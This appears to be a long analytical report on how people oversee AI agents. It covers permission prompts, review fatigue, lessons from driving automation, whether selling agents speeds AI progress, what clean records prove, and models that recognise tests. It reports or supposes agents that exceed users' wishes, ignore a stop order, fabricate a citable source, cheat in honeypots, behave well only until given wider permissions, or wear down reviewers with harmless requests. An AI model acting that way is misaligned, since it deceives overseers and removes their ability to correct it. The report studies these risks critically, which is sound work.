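Asking users how carefully they read permission requests is only a little more informative. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People often overestimate their own diligence, so users may be less careful than these figures suggest.

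### Reviewers and dangerous requests

To test whether people reject dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

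The automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Human reviewers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

These results favour a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. An engineer might check a command more carefully if it could delete her company's database. But the decline over a session is consistent with people getting tired of answering prompts, and real projects can involve far more than 50 prompts.

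Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode and may have chosen differently for different work.

People who don't write software have trouble too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 of them approve or reject each of an agent's 18 actions during a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The participants approved these 40% of the time, even though the prompts described them in plain language.

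Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but a traveller might welcome. Excluding the phone call, the approval rate falls to 32%. The decision by 12 people to let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet is harder to defend.

Yan asked another 35 people to set rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions that the agent asked about. As a result, they blocked fewer of these actions overall than the people who had no rules, yet they felt about equally in control. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger, though the study doesn't establish this.

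### More actions than people can review

An agent can take so many actions that even a very good reviewer misses some harmful ones. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, and a reviewer who sees them all catches 90% of harmful actions. On average, one harmful action will get through every ten days.

If the company expands to 50,000 actions a day, 50 of them will be harmful. If people can review only one in ten, chosen at random, they will see five of the harmful ones and catch 4.5, so 45.5 will get through. The agents will be taking 50 times as many actions, but 455 times as many harmful ones will get through.

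| Actions a day | Who reviews them | Harmful actions caught when reviewed | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A person reviews all | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | A person reviews all | 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 0.86 |
| 50,000 | People review one in ten | 90% | 45.5 |
| 50,000 | People review one in ten | 13.6% | 49.3 |
| 50,000 | A model reviews all | 89%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 5.5 |

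Hiring more reviewers would help, but it would add to labor costs. The people who approved every action in Yan's simulation spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, reviewing 1,000 actions takes a little over two hours, and reviewing 50,000 takes about 110 hours, or a full day's work for nearly 14 people. Real commands would probably take longer to review because they are harder to understand than Yan's descriptions.

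A company could instead have people review only the most dangerous actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 400 of the 50,000 actions would be irreversible, and a person could review them in under an hour. If these included half of the harmful actions, a reviewer who caught 90% of that half would stop 22.5 harmful actions, five times as many as the people who checked 5,000 actions at random.

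Whether human approval keeps agents within bounds depends on recognising which actions can't be undone. A search query that reveals a client's secret is irreversible, but it looks like ordinary reading. Salerno and colleagues found that 98% of the practitioners they surveyed were more comfortable granting read-only access than other permissions, so people are least likely to be suspicious of actions that look like reading.

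Replacing the human reviewer with a model removes fatigue, but the model also makes mistakes. In the earlier tests Anthropic described, its automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

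The same reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would be about 200 a day for the company with 50,000 daily actions. After each block, Anthropic has the agent look for a safer method, and it calls in a person only after repeated blocks. Anthropic says that someone who carefully approves every action might be less safe with the automatic reviewer, though its experiment suggests that few people stay that careful for long. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

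### What a prompt leaves out

A person can read an approval prompt carefully and still not know what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, and some reports involved both problems. For example, a prompt may ask to run an installation script without showing what the script will do, so the user may unknowingly approve the deletion of her files.

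Prompts can also hide harm that comes from several actions together. Suppose an agent asks to copy a customer list into a project folder, and the user agrees because the agent needs the list for its work. An hour later it asks to publish the folder as a website, which she wants, so she agrees again. Neither request looks dangerous, but together they put the customers' details online. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that approving actions one at a time can't reveal this kind of harm, and that a full log reveals it only to someone willing to piece the events together. It proposes that prompts restate the user's original goal and show the combined effect of the actions.

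People may oversee agents better when they review more than a single command at a time. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections must concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people are reading the plans. A plan can't include actions that the agent decides on later, so approving plans works best if the program also prevents the agent from departing from them.

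### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users of Claude Code manually approve fewer of the agent's actions, but Anthropic found that they stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It therefore opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, because such rules would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

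The evidence here supports that objection, but it doesn't show that watching agents prevents much harm. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Interrupting an agent works only if the person notices the problem before the damage is done. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete messages from her real inbox and continue after she told it to stop. If the program itself had required her approval, she would at least have had time to think.

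The agent can also stop and ask on its own. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help when the agent is unsure what its user wants, but they don't protect against an agent that is confident and wrong, or one that tries to avoid being stopped.

### Drivers who only have to watch

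Driving automation provides a long record of what happens when people supervise a machine that usually works, and some writers treat it as a model for agents. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) argues that agents should gain autonomy in stages, as self-driving systems did. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites the standard levels of driving automation as evidence that a scale of autonomy can guide regulation in a dangerous field.

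*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on industrial plants and aircraft, explained the main difficulty. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate. The operator has to watch for rare failures, but even a motivated person can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The operator's skills also fade without practice, although taking over in an emergency requires more skill than routine work. And if the machine makes better or faster decisions than the operator can, the operator has no good way to check them. A programmer who approves an agent's code all day could end up in much the same position.

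Drivers face this situation with partial driving automation, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver has to keep watching and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, has found that drivers pay less attention as they get used to the automation. In a small study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's system as at the start. In another study, people using Tesla's Autopilot learned the timing of its attention reminders and responded just enough to stop the warnings from escalating.

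In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rated the safeguards that 14 partial automation systems used to keep drivers attentive, and found 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. It also found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. By contrast, it has found that automatic emergency braking, which acts when the driver fails to, cuts rear-end crashes by about half. Backup seems to work better when a machine provides it than when a person does, which is a reason to put an automatic check behind a human decision rather than the reverse.

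Waymo, then Google's self-driving car project, planned to sell a system that would drive on motorways while a person supervised. Employees tested the system around 2013. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, later told reporters that cameras had recorded employees using their phones, putting on makeup and, in one case, sleeping at about 56 miles per hour. The company concluded that people who had stopped paying attention couldn't safely take over, and decided to build cars that would never need a person to do so.

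A peer-reviewed comparison published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel to intervene. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have in the same places, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own researchers wrote the comparison, and 56.7 million miles is too few to compare deaths reliably, but these differences are large.

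This record weakens the case for keeping agents in a long stage of human approval. Partial autonomy, in which the machine does most of the work and a customer watches, may be less safe than either no autonomy or full autonomy. But Waymo still introduced full autonomy gradually, keeping trained drivers in its test cars for years and opening its service one area at a time. Even trained supervisors can fail. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Waymo's example therefore supports limiting where an agent can act more than it supports relying on its user's attention.

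### How agents differ from cars

Agents are easier to supervise than self-driving cars in one respect, because they can wait for a person to decide. A program can hold back a payment until the next morning, but a car at motorway speed can't wait while its driver considers what to do. Requiring approval before an action therefore avoids the sudden handover that made Waymo's early system dangerous. Relying on the user to interrupt the agent doesn't avoid this problem, since an agent can delete a folder before its user has finished reading the command.

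In other ways, agents are harder to evaluate than self-driving cars. Driving is a fixed task, and a collision is clearly a failure. An agent might book a hotel in the morning and edit a company's accounts in the afternoon, and a good record at one is little evidence that it will do the other well. Police and insurers have also counted crashes for decades, so Waymo's researchers could compare their cars with human drivers. There is no similar count of how often human assistants disclose a confidential document or delete the wrong file, so a company can't easily tell whether its agents have become safer than the people they replace.

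The most important difference is that a car has no aim that conflicts with its driver's, so its failures don't depend on whether the driver is likely to notice them. A misaligned agent, or an attacker controlling an agent through prompt injection, could act when the user is less likely to notice. In Anthropic's experiment, a dangerous command had about an 83% chance of approval early in a session and about a 95% chance after 50 prompts. An agent could therefore raise the odds of getting such a command approved by making many harmless requests first.

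## Whether deploying limited agents speeds up capable ones

Selling limited agents may lead to dangerous ones sooner, because the revenue funds more capable models or because developers learn how to build them. Habryka and Christiano disagreed about this in 2022, before anyone had made much money from agents.

Habryka thought WebGPT did more to shorten the time until AGI than almost any other work he had seen. He guessed that the average OpenAI researcher shortened that time about ten times as much as a researcher at a rival such as DeepMind, and about 100 times as much as one at most AI research organisations. He considered WebGPT worse in this respect than most of OpenAI's research, partly because he expected it to greatly increase the money AI could earn.

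Christiano thought almost all acceleration came from training more powerful models, or from products that bring in money, excitement and further investment. WebGPT was a research project built on an existing model, so on this view it contributed little to acceleration. He also thought companies would not leave powerful AI systems unused for long.

Both men were partly right. Agents did become lucrative products, as Habryka expected, but this doesn't show that WebGPT caused their success. Facebook's researchers had already connected a language model to a search engine. If another company would have built a browsing agent six months later, WebGPT brought such agents forward by only six months. Christiano's argument is much less reassuring about the agents on sale today, because they are the kind of product he thought speeds up AI.

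In 2023 Habryka and Christiano tried to estimate how much ChatGPT had accelerated AI. Habryka thought it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made the increase 2 to 5%. If progress rose in proportion to spending, an increase of that size for one year would bring AGI forward by about one to two and a half weeks. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks in total. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly toward AGI and that ChatGPT might have started a race between Google and Microsoft.

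### What the timing shows

AI progress has been faster since companies began selling agents. METR measures it by time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon at a 50% success rate was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

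The recent figures are less reliable. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, the results can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

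Even perfect measurements wouldn't show that selling agents caused the faster progress. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, after the faster trend began, so sales of coding agents can hardly have started it. They may have helped sustain it, but developers were also using more computing power and reinforcement learning.

### Revenue and investment

The best evidence that agents speed up AI development is the revenue they bring in. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $4.7 billion in the first. The Wall Street Journal attributes Anthropic's sales lead over OpenAI partly to Claude's coding tool, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

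OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, an unnamed source told Bloomberg. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) credits the growth to agents, new models and lower prices. In September, Axios put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion, but *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) gives a revised figure of $50 billion and attributes the change partly to accounting. The lower figure is more plausible, since $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year.

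Much of this money goes to computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that short-term purchases of computing power turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. Some of the computing power serves customers instead of training new models, so not all of it adds to capability.

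Investors matter as well as customers, because investors' expectations finance most of what AI companies spend, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. OpenAI fits this pattern. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, when its revenue covered slightly less than half of its costs. Its annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

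Anthropic depends less on investors for its current spending. Its revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs in the third quarter, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that the company still has $131 billion after raising $141 billion. Customers therefore seem to have paid for most of Anthropic's growth so far, though the published totals don't separate agents from other products.

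Better models also bring in more revenue, so revenue and capability would rise together even if revenue did not improve capability. Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz blames this partly on customers' dislike of several of its models.

Anthropic's spending commitments may also affect how long it keeps its agents limited. Understanding AI calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending, and asks whether demand for Claude Code is close to its peak. If it is, Anthropic will have a strong incentive to sell agents that can do more with less supervision.

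### Data and engineering skill

Developers can also learn how to make agents more capable by deploying them. When OpenAI found that its long-running model forgot instructions during long tasks, it trained the model to remember them. This made the model safer, but an agent that remembers its instructions is also better at long tasks.

It is less clear how much developers need customers for this. Paid demonstrators taught WebGPT to browse, and Anthropic taught Claude to use a computer by training it on a few simple programs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most improvements in AI algorithms are really improvements in data, but they found almost no public estimates of what companies spend on data. They also expect AI systems to help design training environments for later models. So data may be very important to progress even if customer data isn't.

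Engineering skill carries over from one agent to the next, since a team that has built a browser tool and a way to score long tasks can reuse both. But Christiano doubted that any one project mattered much. Several people independently discovered, within two months of GPT-3's release, that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning. Developers also invented programs like AutoGPT several times before such programs worked well. If one company had held back, others would probably have learned the same things soon after.

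### Agents that build their successors

Developers now use agents to build new models, which is the most direct route from limited agents to capable ones. Most figures on how much of this work agents do come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the share of the company's code written by AI up to May, and Reuters reported in September on the share of research that Claude "leads". Financial Express has a later figure for code, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several others.

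| What the developer measured | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September | Counts code, not its value |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for models released in 2025 | 64% in April 2026 | Covers only one part of research |
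| Share of OpenAI's research computing used by its coding agents | At most 1% in early 2026 | 100 times as much by July | Measures use, not results |

OpenAI published only the hundredfold increase. The starting share must have been 1% or less, because the later share can't exceed 100%.

These figures are good evidence that agents do a lot of the work, but they don't show how much faster research goes. Suppose coding takes 30% of a project's time and agents make it ten times as fast. The project then takes 73% as long, so it goes only about 1.4 times as fast, even if agents write all the code.

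Limiting public access wouldn't stop this kind of acceleration. If Anthropic stopped selling Claude Code, its own engineers could still use it. Strict limits on the agent wouldn't stop it either, since an agent that writes code in a sandbox and submits it for review can still help build a more capable model.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

If agents help build better agents, progress might keep accelerating even without more researchers or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, estimate whether this is already happening. They multiply three numbers:

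- how strongly algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how strongly research effort grows when models become more capable
- how strongly models' capability grows when algorithms improve

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. They put the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Each extra point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

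Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably did little to speed up research. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is a compound gain of about 9% per point, or roughly 60% of what a self-sustaining loop requires. Each gain would then lead to another about 60% as large, so the gains would eventually stop, but they may still speed up progress a great deal because together they would add up to about 2.5 times the initial gain.

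Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a twofold gain would work out to only 4.4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is an average over more than a year in which agents improved quickly. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the return would be 19% per point, above the threshold. They believe the return has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

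Even a loop above the threshold could run into other limits. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and agents might not be able to replace it. Agents might also become very good at making programs run faster, because a computer can check the result, but improve less at judging which research is worth doing.

### Whether gaining a year early costs a year later

Suppose that limited agents do speed up AI. Christiano's overhang argument is that using AI gradually can still be safer, because it avoids a sudden jump later. If better agents bring progress forward by one day now, let *c* be the number of days by which they slow it later, and *v* the value of a later day compared with a day now. Then:

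*net gain in days* = *c* × *v* − 1

Under Christiano's 2023 guesses of 0.5 for *c* and 2 for *v*, the benefits and harms of acceleration cancel out. But he said *c* could be negative, meaning that acceleration now causes more acceleration later. He expected it to be positive in fields with little investment, which can easily expand later, and negative in fields with a lot. Agents were neglected in 2023 and are now among the best-funded parts of AI, so *c* may have fallen below zero. If *c* were −0.2 and *v* were still 2, each day of acceleration would lose the equivalent of 1.4 days.

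*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that early acceleration is dangerous in general because progress grows exponentially, so a small gain early on can bring the first lethal AGI much closer. It adds that if every alignment researcher accepted a little acceleration, the total would soon be large. Christiano had seen similar claims and thought the previous ten years suggested the opposite. He argued that heavy spending early leaves less room to increase spending later. He thought the world would be safer if someone had trained a model like GPT-4 for $250 million in 2012, on many more and worse computers, because going further would then have been extremely expensive.

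*A note about differential technological development* gives a different reason to value every year. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding people doesn't make it much faster. In the paper's example, AGI is 26 years away and work on AI brings it two years closer. If one part of alignment research needed 25 years of consecutive work, it would be unfinished when AGI arrived, however much researchers had learned about everything else.

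The overhang argument therefore holds only if progress slows later because the easy gains are gone, and if researchers learn much more from a year with powerful models than from a year without them. The opposing argument holds only if early gains persist, and it is strongest if essential research is slow, sequential and possible without those models. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for Christiano's view that later time is more valuable, because researchers learned things from it that they couldn't have learned from WebGPT. But this helps only if they have enough time to use what they learn before more capable agents arrive.

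### The calls to slow down

In 2026, some of the people building these agents also began to argue for more time. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" came out in July, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He wrote that AI improving itself "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally.

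Both sides of the earlier argument have reason to support a slower pace now. Anyone who thinks every year matters will welcome the extra time, and Christiano thought time would be most valuable once AI systems were powerful. But if companies stopped releasing agents and kept training larger models in private, they would create the overhang that Christiano feared. He wrote in 2023 that if existing models could transform society with better agent design, the most important thing would be to slow the training of more capable models and get the work done with existing ones.

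Anthropic has unilaterally committed to using the outside evaluators, but not to slowing down. Mowshowitz interprets its stock-market filing to mean that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also concludes that the company's main business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

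## Whether a good record justifies more autonomy

The obvious way to decide when to give an agent more autonomy is to wait until it has worked for a while without causing harm, much as an employer gives a new accountant more authority after a good first year. An agent can build up a record much faster than an accountant can, but its record may be a worse guide to what it will do next.

### What a clean record proves

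Suppose an agent completes *n* tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent and each has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians look for the highest *p* that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time. When *n* is large, the answer is about 3 divided by *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3:

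*95% upper bound on the failure rate* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The true rate could be zero, or high enough to cause 300 failures in the next million tasks. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

| Clean tasks | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in the next million tasks |
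|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Whether 300 failures are acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A travel company could probably tolerate 300 rooms booked for the wrong night, but 300 leaked contracts would be unacceptable to a law firm.

The bound also holds only if somebody notices every failure. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If a company notices failures at that rate, 10,000 tasks with no known failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22 in 10,000, or 2,200 in the next million. The tasks also have to be varied. If the 10,000 tasks were 100 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the agent always handled a given task the same way, the company would have a record of only 100 tasks and a bound of 3%.

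### Why the bound lapses

The bound applies only to the arrangement that produced the record, which includes the model, its tools, the mix of tasks and the people checking its work. If any of these changes, the company has to start counting again or find a reason to think the old record still applies.

A good record is most misleading when the next step is to remove human approval. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its hotel bookings wrong, but the users who approve the bookings catch 99% of the mistakes. Only about one booking in 10,000 goes through with a mistake, so the company has a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes in the first 10,000 bookings. If that happens, and the company calculates from this record that at most 300 of the next million bookings will be wrong, it may remove the approval step, and about 10,000 will be wrong.

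The company could have avoided this by counting every correction as a failure. Requiring users to approve an agent's actions provides useful evidence about whether to give it more autonomy if the company records the actions users reject, since the agent would otherwise have taken them. This evidence is less reliable when users check less carefully.

The count of tasks completed without a failure also starts over with each new model, and developers replace models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its successor on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). To show that Mythos 5.1 failed less than once in a million tasks, a company would have needed three million tasks without a failure in those 69 days, or about 43,500 a day.

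Wider permissions can also change an agent's reasons for behaving well. A misaligned agent might behave well while it has little to gain from misbehaving. Suppose, for illustration, that a company thinks its agent has a 60% chance of being reliable, a 30% chance of being careless, and a 10% chance of waiting for wider permissions before it misbehaves. A good record would lower the chance that the agent is careless, but it would raise both of the other chances, because a reliable agent and a waiting one would both behave well.

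| What the agent is like | Chance before any tasks | Chance after 10,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable: it never fails | 60% | 86% |
| Careless: it fails once in 1,000 tasks | 30% | 0.002% |
| Waiting: it behaves well until it has wider permissions | 10% | 14% |

The clean record makes it very unlikely that the agent is careless, but it slightly raises the chance that the agent is behaving well only until it gets wider permissions, because such an agent would also produce a clean record. Another million clean tasks wouldn't lower that chance. The company would need a different kind of evidence, such as a test of what the agent does when it believes it has the wider permissions.

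### Whether lessons carry over to more capable systems

If one model's record doesn't apply to the next, developers have to rely on the more general claim that safety methods used successfully on one model will also work on a more capable one. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), depends on this claim. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability won't make large jumps as long as developers increase computing power and research effort fairly gradually. Developers can then test their methods on each model, find out which assumptions no longer hold, and prepare for the next few increases in capability rather than for an arbitrarily capable system.

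The assumption is about inputs, not calendar time, so if AI takes over much of the research, many steps could come within a short period, leaving people very little time to react. Shah and colleagues therefore expect that AI may have to do more of the safety work. They also accept that a single jump from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work would very likely bring a major unforeseen problem.

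Gradual progress can still have abrupt results. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a one in a million chance of escaping a sandbox. The chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. If later agents are ten times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to 18%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 86%. A developer who counted only escapes might see none before a disaster, but measuring the agents' hacking skill could reveal the trend. This supports DeepMind's emphasis on testing and is a reason not to wait for accidents.

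Capability may improve a little with each model, but an agent's permissions grow gradually only if the company chooses to expand them that way. A company can let an agent spend money, or act without asking for approval, from one day to the next.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that alignment methods must work the first time they are used on a system able to defeat humanity. People survive the failures of weaker systems and can learn from them. But a system that would take control if it could has no reason to try while it would lose, so its good behaviour during that time is weak evidence of how it will behave once it can win. A slight increase in skill from one system to the next might be enough to make winning possible, which would greatly change the system's reasons to obey.

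DeepMind's plan has a partial answer, because it doesn't rely entirely on the model's good behaviour. Its second line of defence treats the model like an employee who may be working against the company, with restricted access and constant monitoring. When testing safeguards against misuse, Shah and colleagues give the attackers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. The same approach could help show whether a misaligned model would get past its restrictions. The plan covers systems about as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical work, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. Both sides could therefore be right about the systems they have in mind and still disagree about whether developers will learn enough from systems at that level to build superintelligent ones.

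Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, made a more sweeping claim in 2023 in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. People fear AGI because it might quietly plan how to change the world, as humans do. Language models of the time showed little sign of such planning, which some researchers took as good news about AGI. Ruthenis thought it showed only that language models were not on the way to becoming AGI. He compared studying them in order to align AGI to studying gorillas' brains in order to win moral arguments with people.

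On this view, language models were safe because they lacked an ability they would need to do anything revolutionary. A developer who gave them that ability would remove what made them safe. Ruthenis worried that a small design change could do this, and that everybody would still believe afterward that "LLMs are safe".

Some readers replied that AI doesn't have to be smarter than people to transform the world. A well-aligned system that matched human researchers but worked 100 times as fast could do more alignment research in a year than everyone had done so far. Agents might become this useful while doing all their complicated planning in text that people can read. One commenter put the chance of this at about 15%, and another thought it was much higher. The commenter who gave the 15% estimate also argued that careful experiments on current models, such as deliberately building misaligned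 ones, should produce a good deal of relevant data. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been accurate but mostly stood by it.

Ruthenis's argument looks different after 2026. He expected language models to stay safe at any size if developers kept training them the same way. Developers instead added a lot of reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting agents made plans, worked together for days and disguised their commands. If this is the change he warned about, as he could argue, then today's agents are at least partly the kind of system he feared, and their failures provide the data he thought was missing.

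OpenAI's use of recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra resembles the small design change in his scenario, since it lets the model do more reasoning that doesn't appear as text. But OpenAI measured the decline in monitorability and published the results, while the developers in his scenario don't notice what they have lost.

At least one lesson from a weak agent did apply to a much stronger one. In 2021, WebGPT's builders warned that a model able to fill in forms might create its own reliable-looking source. Despite this warning, an OpenAI model that couldn't find the information it needed uploaded a file to a hosting service in October 2025 and later tried to cite it, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express.

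### Agents that recognise a test

Developers test a model's safety in invented situations because they can't wait for real accidents to find out whether it is safe. These tests are less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises them. In an experimental OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model recognised that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Anthropic's recent models recognise tests fairly often. The company's investigators read a model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a judging model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos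 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI's figure comes from a different model and probably a different method, so the two sets of numbers don't form a single trend.

The 43% figure doesn't measure whether the model behaved better or worse because it suspected a test. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this effect for Mythos 5.2, although the company had studied it in Opus 4.6.

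Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all test transcripts, but never in the 43% where it recognises the test. It must then have misbehaved in about 1.75% of the others, so the overall figure understates the problem by less than half. The error would be larger if the model mainly recognises the most tempting situations, where it would otherwise have misbehaved, or if a vague suspicion that scored only 4 or 5 was enough to make it careful.

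A small experiment on Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, suggests that the effect can be big (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The researcher gave models a honeypot, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and sometimes told them in an opening line that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the added line | Cheated with the added line |
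|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Cheating fell by 87% from one model to the next when the tester announced the test, but by 40% without the announcement. The researcher did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and tested only this one change to the prompt, which had seemed the most telling in an earlier post. Even so, the result is a good reason for developers to run important tests both with and without the announcement.

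OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often a model recognises tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This could backfire if developers trained models until the signs of recognition disappeared. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that a model trained to satisfy a monitor may learn to hide its bad behaviour rather than stop it.

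### Whether developers have reduced reward hacking

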